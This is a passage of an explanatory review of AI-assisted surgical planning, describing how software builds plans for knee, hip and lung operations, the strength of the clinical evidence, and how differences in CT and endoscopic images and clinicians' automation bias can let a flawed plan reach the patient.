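# Clinician oversight of AI-assisted surgical planning: image standardisation and over-reliance

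## What does AI do when it plans an operation?

AI-assisted surgical planning uses machine-learning software to turn a patient's medical images into a proposal for treatment, called an AI-generated plan. The plan may give the size and position of an artificial joint, map the vessels a surgeon must divide to remove part of a lung, or advise whether a tumour can be removed through an endoscope or needs an operation. Before this software existed, surgeons laid outlines of implants over X-ray films, or scrolled through a CT scan and pieced the anatomy together in their heads. Software now does much of the measuring and drawing, but a clinician still accepts, changes or rejects the plan before anyone acts on it. Patients depend on this step, called approval, to catch a bad plan.

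The errors a clinician can catch when approving a plan depend on the earlier steps that produced it. Knee replacement is a good example because the plan ends in a short list of numbers, each of which can be traced to its origin.

### A knee replacement, from scan to saw

In a total knee replacement (total knee arthroplasty), the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone (femur) and shin bone (tibia) and caps them with metal components, with a plastic liner between them. *Comparison of traditional template measurements and artificial intelligence preoperative planning* (Min, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hospital in Nanjing planned the operation with a commercial program, AI KNEE. The patient lies flat with both legs straight while a CT scanner images the leg from the centre of the hip joint to the centre of the ankle, in slices 1 mm thick. The scan has to cover this whole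 length because the software later draws a line from hip to ankle. Other systems start from an MRI scan.

The next step is segmentation, which means marking which pixels, or voxels (their three-dimensional equivalent), belong to which organ, bone, vessel or tumour. Here the software labels the femur and tibia and builds a 3D model of each. Technicians can do the same work with conventional tools, but more slowly. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning*, a review of knee software, cites one system that cut segmentation from about 129 minutes to under four. All later steps depend on this one. If the software mislabels a bony spur as part of the normal joint surface, the error carries into every measurement that uses that surface.

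The software then locates landmarks on the finished bone models, which are points it can find reliably even on a damaged joint. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022), a study with authors at the planning company Materialise, used 26 landmarks. They define the mechanical axis of the whole leg, the long axis of each bone, the rotation of the femur and the backward slope of the top of the tibia.

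Once the axes are in place, the software chooses an implant size, positions the implant on the bone model and checks the fit. Lambrechts and colleagues defined 57 measurements for this purpose. One detects notching, where the upper tip of a tilted femoral component undercuts the bone and raises the risk of a later fracture. Others detect overhang, where metal sticks out past the cut bone and irritates the soft tissue. They also detect underhang on the tibia, where uncovered bone can waste away and let the implant loosen.

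The result is a plan with 14 degrees of freedom, seven for each component.

| What can change | Femoral component | Tibial component |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Implant size | Implant size |
| Tilt, from the front | Varus/valgus angle (towards bow-legged or knock-kneed) | Varus/valgus angle |
| Tilt, from the side | Flexion/extension angle | Posterior slope |
| Twist about the leg's long axis | Internal/external rotation | Internal/external rotation |
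| Depth of the main cut | Distal resection depth | Proximal resection depth |
| Front-to-back position | Depth of the posterior cut | Anterior/posterior displacement |
| Side-to-side position | Medial/lateral displacement | Medial/lateral displacement |

Before approving the plan, the surgeon views it on a screen. Any of the 14 values can be changed in steps of half a millimetre or half a degree, and surgeons often make changes. To carry out the approved plan, the surgeon can use a patient-specific guide, a block shaped to fit the patient's bone that directs the saw. Navigation systems, augmented-reality displays and surgical robots do the same job with a screen, a headset or a mechanical arm.

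A surgeon may change a plan without having found a mistake in it, because surgeons disagree about how a replaced knee should be aligned. Mechanical alignment aims for a straight line from hip to ankle, kinematic alignment tries to restore the knee the patient had before arthritis, and anatomical alignment keeps the slight natural tilt of the joint line. Lambrechts and colleagues note that the evidence does not establish which of these serves patients best in the long run. They therefore trained a separate model for each of 39 surgeons, drawing on a collection of 5,409 past cases and treating that surgeon's own corrected plans as the right answers. The models matched the approved femoral size in 82.2% of cases, against 68.4% for the manufacturer's default plan. These figures measure agreement with each surgeon's choices, which can vary even for the same case. Lambrechts and colleagues cite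 a test in which five surgeons planned 40 cases more than once and agreed poorly with themselves on three of the planning values.

A plan can therefore contain measurement errors, or it can have aims that a surgeon disagrees with. If the software puts the centre of the hip in the wrong place, anyone can show the error by checking the point against the scan. But a scan cannot settle whether to make the leg straight or restore the slight bow the patient used to have. This makes it harder to judge oversight by counting the changes surgeons make, since a surgeon may change a plan out of preference or accept one that contains a measurement error.

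### Vessel maps, tumour depth and written advice

Lung surgery uses a different kind of plan, a 3D model of the patient's anatomy. The surgeon who approves it still has to work out where to cut. For a small early cancer, surgeons increasingly remove one segment of the lung (a segmentectomy) instead of a whole lobe. They must find and divide the artery, vein and airway that serve that segment, and the branching differs from person to person. *Patients-specific virtual surgical navigation for lung segmentectomy*, an observational study at two hospitals, describes a typical pipeline. Staff upload a CT scan with 1 mm slices, taken after an injection of contrast dye, and a neural network turns it into a 3D model of the airways, arteries, veins and tumour that the surgeon can rotate and take apart on screen. The study excluded patients whose scans had motion blur or showed the vessels poorly.

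The plan for an early bowel tumour may depend entirely on how far it has grown into the submucosa, the layer beneath the bowel lining. Cheang, Han and Jie (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*, describe models that estimate this depth from endoscopic images. Beyond 1,000 micrometres (one millimetre), the risk of spread to the lymph nodes rises and the patient usually needs surgery. Overestimating the depth can lead to an unnecessary major operation, and underestimating it can leave cancer behind.

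Researchers score yes-or-no predictions like these by sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears. For tumour depth, "diseased" means deeply invasive and "healthy" means shallow. A model can have high overall accuracy and still be weak on one of these measures. Cheang and colleagues list a model, tested on 1,392 images from ten centres, with an accuracy of 87.3% and a specificity of 94.4% but a sensitivity of 59.8%. It missed about two in five deep tumours, but its accuracy was still high because shallow tumours made up most of the test set.

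The same model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) of 0.851. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen deep tumour above a randomly chosen shallow one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To classify tumours from these scores, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and a lower cut-off catches more deep tumours but causes more false alarms. Because AUC covers all cut-offs, a clinician cannot work out from a high AUC how many deep tumours the model will miss at the cut-off in use.

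A plan can also be written text. A language model, software trained to generate text, can take scan reports, pathology results and a medical history and produce a treatment recommendation like one from a meeting of cancer specialists. Often the model receives only a radiologist's description of the images. The clinician then has no bone model to rotate or vessel to trace, and must check the advice against the patient's record and medical knowledge.

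### Does planning this way help?

For joint replacement, researchers usually check whether the planned implant size matched the one the surgeon put in. They usually compare AI planning with two-dimensional templating, which Glinkowski, Spalińska and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedics*, define as overlaying implant templates on ordinary X-rays, by hand or digitally. Templating is cheap but imprecise, because X-rays magnify and flatten the bone. *3D imaging‐based AI models outperform demographic models and excel in tibial sizing*, a review of knee planning, cites mismatches in up to 48% of femoral and 55% of tibial components.

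Min and colleagues compared AI planning with templating in a small randomised trial, with 24 patients in each group and one surgeon performing every operation. The planned femoral size was exactly right in 91.7% of patients with AI planning and 66.7% with templating; for the tibia, it was 87.5% and 62.5%. Operations took an average of 68 minutes with AI planning and 85 with templating. Pain scores were lower in the AI group for the first two weeks and similar by one month, while knee-function scores were still higher at three months.

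These are good results, but they do not isolate the effect of the AI. The AI group had a CT scan and a 3D model while the control group had flat X-rays, so the trial tested the AI and the change in imaging together. The surgeon also knew the planned size before operating, so agreement between plan and implant reflects both the quality of the plan and the surgeon's willingness to follow it. A surgeon who followed every plan blindly would produce 100% agreement. Min and colleagues also report better leg alignment in the AI group, but they describe a single set of cutting depths and angles for all patients, which makes it unclear how the plan improved the alignment.

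The larger literature on hip replacement has the same difficulty. Taghavi, Salmani and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*, reviewed 32 studies and pooled results for conventional 3D planning and AI planning separately, comparing each with X-ray templating. Conventional 3D planning multiplied the odds of an exact match by 2.00 for the femoral stem and 5.32 for the socket. AI planning multiplied them by 3.27 and 3.96. The margins of error for the two methods overlap for both parts, and the reviewers found no study that directly compared AI with conventional 3D planning. Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning*, pooled eight studies with 1,371 participants and also compared 3D AI planning with 2D templating.

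One entry in the review by Taghavi and colleagues reports results for all three methods in 59 hips. X-ray templating predicted the exact stem size in 29 hips and the exact socket size in 24. Conventional 3D planning did so in 45 and 42, and AI planning in 42 and 44. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from using 3D, and AI seems to make planning faster and less manual.

AI can still improve accuracy when the image stays the same. *Use of Artificial Intelligence on Imaging and Preoperatory Planning* describes a study in which a model and experienced surgeons both sized knee implants from X-rays. They came within one size about equally often, but the model's rate of exact agreement was more than 22% higher. The same review mentions other models that brought no significant improvement. How much an exact match matters is debatable, since *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*,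 another review, found that models' exact-size accuracy for knees ranged from about 40% to 89%, while their accuracy within one size ranged from 88% to nearly 100%.

AI planning has clearer benefits for implant sizing than for patients. In a review by Taghavi and colleagues, AI planning of hip operations was associated with about 16 minutes less operating time, 36 ml less blood loss and a leg-length difference 1.6 mm smaller. The gain on a standard hip-function score was 0.73 points, but patients need a gain of roughly 16 to 18 points to notice an improvement. Every AI study in the review came from China, and most used the same program. Across orthopaedic AI more widely, Glinkowski and colleagues judged that only seven of 40 selected studies met the key criteria for a prospective design or validation at several outside centres.

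Most of the lung evidence concerns 3D reconstruction in general, whether software or a technician did the segmenting. *Three-Dimensional Reconstruction and Virtual Simulation of Patient-Specific Anatomy for Procedural Planning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies of segmentectomy with 1,424 patients. Reconstruction was associated with roughly half the odds of a complication (odds ratio 0.53) and far fewer inadequate margins around the tumour, though the margin result comes from three studies with 294 patients. It did not shorten operations overall. Only one of the ten studies was randomised. The two that matched similar patients before comparing them found operations 19 minutes longer with 3D planning, while the rest found them 10 minutes shorter, which suggests that differences between the patients explain some of the apparent benefit.

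A newer randomised trial, *Impact of patient-specific three-dimensional reconstruction on surgical planning and perioperative outcomes* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It assigned 144 patients to planning with a 3D model or with conventional CT views. Both groups had thin-slice CT, so they differed in how surgeons saw the anatomy. Unexpected events during surgery, such as an injured vessel or an unplanned extra resection, occurred in 6.9% of the 3D group and 30.6% of the control group. Surgeons cut the wrong vessel or airway eight times in the control group and never in the 3D group. They achieved a margin of at least 2 cm in 84.7% of the 3D group and 66.7% of the control group. The critical phase of the operation was 20 minutes shorter in the 3D group, with a larger reduction for junior surgeons, but total operating time and complications within 30 days were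 about the same.

The surgeons in that trial knew which method they were using, and by chance the control group had more patients with poorly developed fissures between the lobes (25 against 15), which make the dissection harder. The fall in wrong cuts is still the best evidence that a 3D plan can prevent surgical errors. But because the control group had no 3D model, the trial cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of having a model.

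Few studies compare AI with human work on the same task, and those that do are small. *AI-based chest CT semantic segmentation algorithm enables semi-automated lung cancer surgery planning* reports that, across 27 cases, an early model identified lung vessels correctly in 82.8% of instances, against 78.8% and 77.0% for two junior surgeons. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted surgical simulation system based on non-enhanced computed tomography images*, compared an AI system with conventional semi-automatic reconstruction in 125 past patients and then in 38 whom they randomised. In the larger group, building a model took 2.5 minutes with AI and 15.3 minutes with the conventional method. Surgeons who checked the models against 43 operation videos found 95.0% of structures correct with AI and 86.9% with the conventional method. An employee of the developer helped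 design the study. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term efficacy evaluation of artificial intelligence-based three-dimensional reconstruction of chest CT*, also report better results with AI reconstruction. However, their comparison group had a wire inserted through the chest wall to mark the tumour, and patients' preferences influenced which method they received, so the study cannot show what the AI added.

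### How a bad plan gets through

Oversight fails when the image misleads the software and the clinician does not notice.

The software is most likely to make mistakes on images that differ from those it was trained on. This difference, called domain shift, can come from another scanner, other settings or another kind of patient, and it can lower accuracy without any visible fault in the image. Cheang and colleagues note that liver-imaging models trained at a single centre often do worse on other scanners and in other populations. Unusual anatomy has a similar effect, and a mislabelled artery can look as clear on screen as a correctly labelled one. According to the review *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery*, lung systems classify segmental vessels and airways with 97% to 98% accuracy in selected patients, but a model trained on typical branching may mislabel a small or aberrant vessel.

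Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a surgeon to act on wrong advice, such as an implant one size too large, or to overlook something the machine did not flag, such as a second vein missing from the map. Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Under-reliance is also a problem because a surgeon who ignores a correct vessel map has to reconstruct the anatomy mentally, as the control group did in the trial by Liao and colleagues. Both problems arise in the hardest cases, patients with unusual anatomy, because that is when the map is most likely to contain an error and when the surgeon most needs it.

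## How do differences between scans change the plan?

Planning software can produce different results from two CT images made from the same scan. A CT scanner records how much X-rays weaken as they cross the body from many angles, and a computer calculates the image from those readings. Radiographers choose the radiation dose, slice thickness and image sharpness, usually with a human reader in mind. People adjust easily to a slightly blurred or grainy image, but software works from the brightness of each voxel, so the same blur can make it misplace the edge of a bone or miss a small vessel.

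Most experiments on differences between scans come from radiotherapy and lung cancer screening, and they measure only the outline or label that the software produces. The studies that measure the effect on implant size are mainly in hip replacement, where surgeons, not AI, did the planning.

### Slice thickness

Slice thickness is the depth of tissue averaged into one CT or MRI image. A vessel 2 mm wide that runs across a 5 mm slice fills at most 40% of the slice's depth, so it shows at no more than 40% of its true contrast. This partial volume effect also blurs surfaces that slope through the slice, and a bone model built from thick slices has steps where the real bone is smooth.

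In an early experiment, Huang, Rhee and colleagues (2021, *Impact of slice thickness, pixel size, and CT dose*) used raw CT data from 11 patients with head and neck cancer to produce 183 versions of the scans. They varied the slice thickness from 0.6 to 10 mm, and separately varied the pixel size and the simulated dose. Two programs then outlined 16 structures that radiotherapy should spare. One was a neural network, and the other fitted outlines from 12 earlier patients to the new scan. The researchers compared outlines by the Dice score, which is twice the volume two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines that do not overlap score 0.

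Above a slice thickness of 3 mm, the network's Dice score fell by about 0.03 for each extra millimetre. Outlines of small structures such as the optic nerves changed more than those of large ones such as the brain. Huang and colleagues compared each outline with the one the same program had drawn on 3 mm slices, so the scores measure how much the outlines changed, not how accurate they were. An outline from 1 mm slices could score lower because it was more accurate. Both programs also converted every scan to 2.5 mm slices before they started, which discarded much of the detail in the thinner ones. A hospital that switches to thin slices gains little if its software does the same.

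Juergensen, Rischen and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into geometric deviations of medical 3d-printing*, measured CT-based models against a known shape. They printed a plastic test piece resembling the top of the thigh bone, measured it with an optical scanner, and took CT scans at five slice thicknesses from 0.4 to 5 mm, using both a soft-tissue and a bone setting at each thickness. Three programs segmented the scans at seven brightness cut-offs, producing 210 models. The researchers then added up the errors from segmentation, smoothing and 3D printing. The total error averaged 0.01 mm (standard deviation 0.23 mm) with 0.4 mm slices and good settings, and 0.35 mm (standard deviation 0.80 mm) with 5 mm slices. Errors of that size matter for a patient-specific cutting guide, which has to sit flush on the bone.

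The 5 mm example also used a different cut-off and heavier smoothing, so slice thickness does not account for the whole gap. The programs found the bone by brightness alone, without AI, and the test piece sat in air. Real bone has muscle around it, which makes its edge harder to find.

Differences among thinner slices seem to matter much less. *Exploring CT pixel and voxel size effect on anatomic modeling*, a study that checked jaw models against cadavers, found 5 mm slices significantly worse than 0.67, 1.25 and 3 mm slices, which did not differ significantly from one another. But the right thickness depends on the structure. According to *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, slices of 3 to 5 mm can be enough for measuring whole organs, while brain metastases on MRI may need thinner slices than liver tumours on CT. The guidance also warns against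 computing thin slices from thick ones, because the software may add detail that was not in the patient.

Models that use a tumour's texture as well as its outline are even more sensitive to differences between scans. *Deep learning–based CT slice synthesis improves radiomic feature reproducibility and discriminative performance* reported that only 0.9% of the numerical features extracted from lung nodules were reproducible between 1 mm and 5 mm slices.

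### Reconstruction kernel

The reconstruction kernel is a filter applied to raw CT data that makes the image either sharper but noisier, or smoother. Radiologists prefer sharp kernels for fine detail in bone and lung, and smooth ones for soft tissue. A single scan can yield both versions, so staff can send the wrong one to the planning software even when the scanner works correctly.

Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, tested a commercial program on several versions of each scan from 300 people in a Tianjin screening trial. The program had to decide whether the scan contained a nodule (a small spot in the lung) that should determine the patient's follow-up, and two radiologists agreed on the correct answers. Sensitivity was 77.5% on 1 mm slices with a medium-soft kernel, but 31.5% with a sharp kernel.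 Specificity changed little, at 87.3% and 91.0%.

The program detected 87.4% of the important nodules with the medium-soft kernel and 82.0% with the sharp one, a difference that could be due to chance. With the sharp kernel, however, it wrongly labelled 46 of 62 nodules as calcified, and the screening rules exclude calcified nodules. Changing the slice thickness from 1 mm to 2 mm did not significantly affect any of these results.

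The radiologists had judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which gives that kernel some advantage, but this can hardly explain an error in three-quarters of the nodules. However, the study tested only one version of one program, and some of its authors worked for the developer.

In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) found a smaller effect when measuring 155 nodules on soft and sharp versions of the same scans. The average diameter changed by only 0.27 mm, but eight nodules (5.2%) crossed the 6 mm or 8 mm threshold at which guidelines recommend different follow-up. In a larger set of 367 nodules, 12% of those between 6 and 10 mm crossed a threshold, and none above 10 mm did. Similarly, a small change in measurement could affect the choice of implant, but only if the patient is between two sizes.

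In both experiments, the software found about as many nodules with either kernel, but it made errors in measuring or labelling them. A clinician who sees a nodule correctly circled on the screen has little reason to suspect the measurement or label beside it.

For bone, the choice of kernel may matter less when the other settings are well chosen. Juergensen and colleagues found no noticeable difference between kernels near the best brightness cut-off. At higher cut-offs, noise in images made with sharp kernels left holes and islands in the model's surface.

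### Dose and noise

A lower radiation dose makes a CT image grainier, but this seems to do less harm than thick slices or a sharp kernel. When Huang and colleagues simulated doses down to 10% of the original, the neural network's outlines barely changed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an earlier paper by Soliman, gives a likely reason: random noise brightens some voxels and darkens others, so a structure's average brightness stays the same. Thick slices do change that average, because they mix the structure with its surroundings.

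In Soliman's later experiments, noise still lowered the software's confidence that a nodule was present, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not change the measured size. The software rarely missed a nodule entirely.

*Precise Liver Tumor Segmentation in CT Using a Hybrid Deep Learning-Radiomics Framework* (2025) also reports good robustness in liver scans, where adding noise and changing the overall brightness by up to 10% lowered the Dice score by less than one percentage point. However, artificial changes like these can mislead. Compared with the real kernel, Soliman's simulated kernel shifted nodule diameters nearly four times as much, by about 1 mm, but altered the fine texture of the image far less.

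### Contrast phase

Before many scans, staff inject an iodine dye that makes blood vessels and tissue with a rich blood supply look brighter. The image then depends on how soon after the injection they scan. In the liver, the arterial phase comes at about 35 to 45 seconds and the portal venous phase at about 65 to 70 seconds. A tumour can stand out in one phase and blend into the liver in another.

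*TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of scan differences in a competition to segment liver tumours. Thirteen teams took part over two years, and the test set included scans from 70 patients at one Egyptian and two Chinese hospitals. The best method averaged a Dice score of 0.754 on venous-phase scans and 0.57 on scans without contrast.

Radiologists did no better. When two of them outlined tumours independently, their agreement was 0.742 in the venous phase and 0.574 without contrast, though each figure comes from only 16 cases. Outlines drawn using all the phases covered 24% to 45% more tumour volume than outlines drawn from the non-contrast scan alone. If a surgeon plans a liver resection from a scan without contrast, some of the tumour may therefore be invisible to both the surgeon and the software, and even careful checking against that scan would not reveal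 it.

Developers can reduce part of the problem by training models on more varied scans. In *Transformer-based cardiac substructure segmentation from contrast and non-contrast computed tomography* (2025), a heart model trained only on non-contrast scans did worse on contrast scans for every structure. A model trained on both kinds showed no significant difference for five of eight structures.

*Self-supervised pretraining in the wild imparts image acquisition robustness* (Jiang and Veeraraghavan, 2024) reports a similar result for lung tumours. One type of network, trained from scratch, scored 0.58 on scans with contrast and 0.48 on scans without. After preliminary training on more than 10,000 varied CT scans, it scored 0.70 and 0.68. A conventional network gained much less from the same preliminary training, scoring 0.52 and 0.38 afterwards. The scans with and without contrast came from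 different patients, so the gaps may partly reflect differences between their tumours.

### Scanner make and hospital

TriALS provides some evidence that software need not do worse when it moves to another hospital, even if the scans differ. The hospitals used eight scanner models, and their pixel sizes and slice thicknesses differed measurably, but the teams' venous-phase Dice scores did not differ significantly between hospitals (p > 0.20). The winning method scored 0.721, 0.791 and 0.750 at the three hospitals without any local adjustment.

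The test was weak because it compared six or seven team scores per centre instead of individual patients. Elbatel and colleagues call the result inconclusive, not proof that the centres were equivalent. The scans were also fairly alike in the ways that matter most. All had slices between 0.63 and 1.56 mm, and none used a sharp kernel. The benchmark therefore suggests that good software can handle different scanners when the slices are thin and the images are smooth, but it did not test 5 mm slices or a bone kernel. PASTA, an existing program, also did worse at some centres than others, scoring 0.700 on the Egyptian venous-phase scans and 0.513 at the outside Chinese hospital.

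The scanner's manufacturer may matter less than its settings. Soliman compared soft and sharp images from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners and found that changing the reconstruction kernel shifted a nodule detector's internal representation in almost the same direction for all four. In testing, a weakness found on one manufacturer's sharp images would therefore probably appear on another's, although the study covered only one detector.

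MRI is harder to assess because nearly all of these experiments used CT. CT brightness follows a fixed physical scale on which water is zero. Ordinary MRI brightness has no such scale and changes with the scanner and pulse sequence, so software may not tolerate a new MRI scanner as well as a new CT scanner.

### Metal and patient position

Metal blocks X-rays so strongly that it causes bright and dark streaks in a CT image. Patients who need surgical planning often already have metal in their bodies, such as an artificial hip on the other side or screws from an old fracture. A program that identifies bone by its brightness can mistake a bright streak for bone or miss real bone in a dark one. There is little evidence on how much this changes a surgical plan. *Preclinical validation of a novel deep learning‐based metal artifact correction algorithm* (Guo, Zou and colleagues, 2023) tested streak-removal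 software on a vertebral specimen with screws in it. One of the tests was segmentation of the vertebra and nearby muscle, but the study did not include planning an operation from the corrected images.

Position can make a plan wrong even if the segmentation is right. A lung scan shows the lungs full of air, but the surgeon operates on a collapsed lung and pulls it aside to reach the vessels. *Deformable lung models for anatomical lung resections* (Mank, Kieft and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3D model that surgeons can bend with a mouse to match what they see, though it does not yet simulate the collapse. For hip X-rays, radiographers turn the patient's feet inwards so that the neck of the thigh bone lies parallel to the detector, but a patient with a broken hip may be in too much pain for that.

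### X-ray magnification and the hip cup

An X-ray beam spreads out from its source, so the image of a hip is larger than the hip. Magnification equals the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to hip. Software has to divide lengths measured on the image by the magnification to get the true size in millimetres, whether a surgeon or a neural network draws the outline. CT doesn't need this correction because each voxel has a known size.

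Suppose the cup that fits a patient's hip socket measures 60 mm on the X-ray. If the software assumes a magnification of 120%, it plans a cup of 60 ÷ 1.20 = 50 mm. If the true magnification is 115%, the cup should be 60 ÷ 1.15 = 52.2 mm. Cups commonly come in 2 mm steps, so the planned cup is about one size too small.

The table repeats the calculation for other magnifications, with the source 100 cm from the detector. The top and bottom rows are the extremes reported in the literature.

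| True magnification | Height of hip above detector | True cup size | Error in a 50 mm plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 109% | 8.3 cm | 55.0 mm | 5.0 mm too small |
| 115% | 13.0 cm | 52.2 mm | 2.2 mm too small |
| 120% | 16.7 cm | 50.0 mm | none |
| 128% | 21.9 cm | 46.9 mm | 3.1 mm too large |

Body size accounts for some of this variation, because a larger patient's hips lie further from the detector. Ashkenazi, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of patient body mass index and sex*, measured an average magnification of 120.7% in 97 patients, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The average was 121.8% in obese patients and 119.9% in the rest. Their formula adds 0.23 points for each unit of body mass index and subtracts one point for men. Its estimate was within 2% of the measured value in 86% of patients, but they derived the formula from those same patients, and two earlier studies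 that they cite found no link with body mass index.

Radiographers can instead measure the magnification each time. They place a metal ball of known size beside the hip, and if a 25 mm ball appears 30 mm wide, the magnification is 120%. This works only if the ball is at the same height as the hip. A ball too close to the X-ray source looks too large, and the software then plans an implant that is too small. *Accuracy of Total Hip Arthroplasty Templating Using Set Calibration Magnifications* (Schapira, Madanipour and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that a 3.5 cm error in height changes the cup by one size. This agrees with the difference between the 115% and 120% rows of the table.

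Because markers are so easily misplaced, some surgeons prefer to assume a fixed magnification. Schapira and colleagues used 118%, and their planned cup size matched the implanted size in 61% of hips and was within two sizes in 96%. As in the knee trial by Min and colleagues, the surgeon knew the planned size when choosing the implant.

An audit at York Hospital came closest to following an imaging error through to the implant. In *Effect of Marker Ball Positioning on Templating Accuracy in Hip Arthroplasty*, Tetley, Cox and colleagues (2026) compared the planned and implanted sizes of the ball at the top of the thigh bone in patients with broken hips. The sizes differed by an average of 2.82 mm in 50 patients. The team then gave radiology staff a 30-minute lesson on placing the marker ball and put up posters. In the next 37 patients, the average difference was 1.51 mm, and exact matches rose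 from 12% to 24%.

The audit had no control group, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The share of X-rays with a fully visible marker fell from 96% to 86%, and the audit excluded patients without one. Tetley and colleagues did not report how far each marker was from its proper place, so better placement is a likely but unmeasured explanation.

If the plan gives the wrong implant size, surgeons can try other components during the operation and choose a different one. Schapira and colleagues cite evidence that patients do equally well when the implant differs from the plan by a size or more. However, a wrong size in the plan may lengthen the operation, or leave the surgeon without the right part if the hospital has ordered only the planned sizes. *Bi-planar calibration method for templating of hip joint arthroplasty* notes that surgeons have traditionally accepted a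 plan within one size, but that robotic surgery may need more precision.

### Landmarks and short axes

The same error in placing a landmark causes a larger error in angle when the software draws a shorter line. If a landmark at one end of an axis of length L is off to the side by a distance d, the axis tilts by arctan(d/L). An error of 2 mm tilts a 400 mm axis, roughly the length of a thigh bone, by 0.3 degrees, but tilts a 50 mm axis, such as a line across the back of the knee, by 2.3 degrees. Surgeons adjust knee plans in half-degree steps, so the smaller tilt is less than one step and the larger is more than four.

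This is why software can be fairly rough at the hip and ankle. *Fully automated workflow for designing patient-specific orthopaedic implants* describes a knee-planning program with an average segmentation error of 0.4 mm. Its larger errors were at the bony tip of the inner ankle and the outer top of the thigh bone, and they hardly affected the long axes of the leg. Errors matter more for the rotation of the femoral component, because software sets it from a short line across the lower end of the thigh bone, joining either the bumps on each side or the backs of the two rounded ends.

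How much a tilt matters also depends on the surgeon's aim. *Robotic-Assisted Kinematically Aligned Total Knee Arthroplasty*, a surgical guide, explains that a surgeon who adjusts the implant to balance the ligaments can compensate for a landmark error, while one trying to reproduce a preset alignment cannot. The robot company's product specialist typically marks the landmarks without guidance from the surgeon, but the guide recommends that the two do it together for about the first 20 cases. The guide also reports that the robot underestimates the backward slope of the shin bone by 1 to 2 degrees, and describes entering 6 or 7 degrees to get 5.

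A consistent error like this is hard to catch because no single plan looks unusual. *Inherent Bias in ROSA® Zimmer Biomet Pre-Op Planning* gives another example, from a system that builds a 3D model of the knee from X-rays. In 55 patients, the system placed the leg an average of 0.83 degrees further towards bow-legged than senior consultants did.

Few studies have tested how differences between scans change the plan for spinal screws or resection margins. *Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions*, a 2026 study of spinal planning software, used only slices of 0.5 to 1.0 mm, so it cannot show where the screws would go if a hospital supplied 3 mm slices.

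### Why a perfect scan does not cure unusual anatomy

A better scan can show detail that a blurred one missed, but it does not help when the software misreads an unusual artery that was already clear.

Unusual branching is common in the lungs. *Advances in the Application of Three‐Dimensional Reconstruction in Thoracic Surgery*, a 2025 review, reports that more than 30% of people have variations in their lung vessels. Surgeons identify fewer than 80% of these variations from ordinary CT views and 85% to 87% with a 3D model, so they still miss more than one in eight with the model.

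Mank and colleagues checked AI lung models against videos of the operations in 30 patients whose scans all had slices of 1 mm or less. Average accuracy was 98.7% for arteries, 97.6% for veins and 100% for airways. But one patient's model contained an artery that did not exist, another lacked a real artery, and two contained veins that did not exist. The software also left out some very small vessels of a kind missing from its training data. In one patient, it drew two vessels leaving the main trunk, when a single vessel left the trunk and divided further along.

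Four of the 30 patients, or 13%, therefore had a model with at least one wrong vessel. Errors can affect this many patients even when accuracy per vessel is high. If software gets each vessel right 98% of the time and an operation involves eight vessels, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, assuming that errors are independent. The 98% figure is the upper end of the range that *Emerging technologies in thoracic surgery* cites.

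None of the errors in the 30 patients led to a complication during surgery, but the study was small, one of its authors worked for the company behind the software, and the cameras could not show every vessel. The surgeon can check an invented vessel on the model against the original scan, but a missing artery isn't on the model to check, so the surgeon will find it before the operation only by tracing the vessels on the scan independently.

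## How do differences between endoscopic images change the treatment choice?

An endoscope is a camera on a flexible tube, and the doctor who steers it controls much of what the image shows. The endoscopist rinses mucus off the lining, pumps in gas to stretch the folds, and chooses the distance, lighting, angle and moment for each picture. Radiographers make choices too, but a CT scanner repeats the same protocol on the next patient. Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Endoscopic Artificial Intelligence*, note that image quality depends heavily on the operator in endoscopy, unlike in CT or MRI.

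The endoscopist's technique can determine whether a sign of deep cancer appears. *Endoscopic diagnosis and treatment in gastric cancer* describes the "non-extension sign", a raised, trapezoid patch that remains over a deep tumour when gas stretches the stomach wall around it. In one large group of patients, the sign identified deep cancers with 92.0% sensitivity and 97.7% specificity. If the endoscopist does not inflate the stomach enough, neither a doctor nor a program can check for the sign.

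A video processor then adjusts contrast and sharpness, depending on the enhancement setting, before the image reaches the screen. *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems on performance* (Jong, Kusters and colleagues, 2025) reports that a hospital's technical staff often choose this setting in advance, that most endoscopists do not change it, and that many may not know about it. No setting is the clear default, so two rooms in the same hospital can use different ones.

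The evidence on treatment choice comes mainly from stored images of stomach tumours that doctors had already removed. The controlled experiments on image differences covered other tasks, namely finding early cancer in the oesophagus and classifying bowel polyps.

### Endoscopic removal or surgery

Early stomach cancer is confined to the mucosa (the inner lining) or the submucosa beneath it. An endoscopist can usually cure a mucosal tumour by endoscopic submucosal dissection, which removes the tumour in one piece by cutting through the submucosa under it. Once a tumour has grown more than 500 micrometres into the submucosa, the risk of spread to the lymph nodes rises substantially. The patient then usually needs a gastrectomy, in which a surgeon removes part or all of the stomach.

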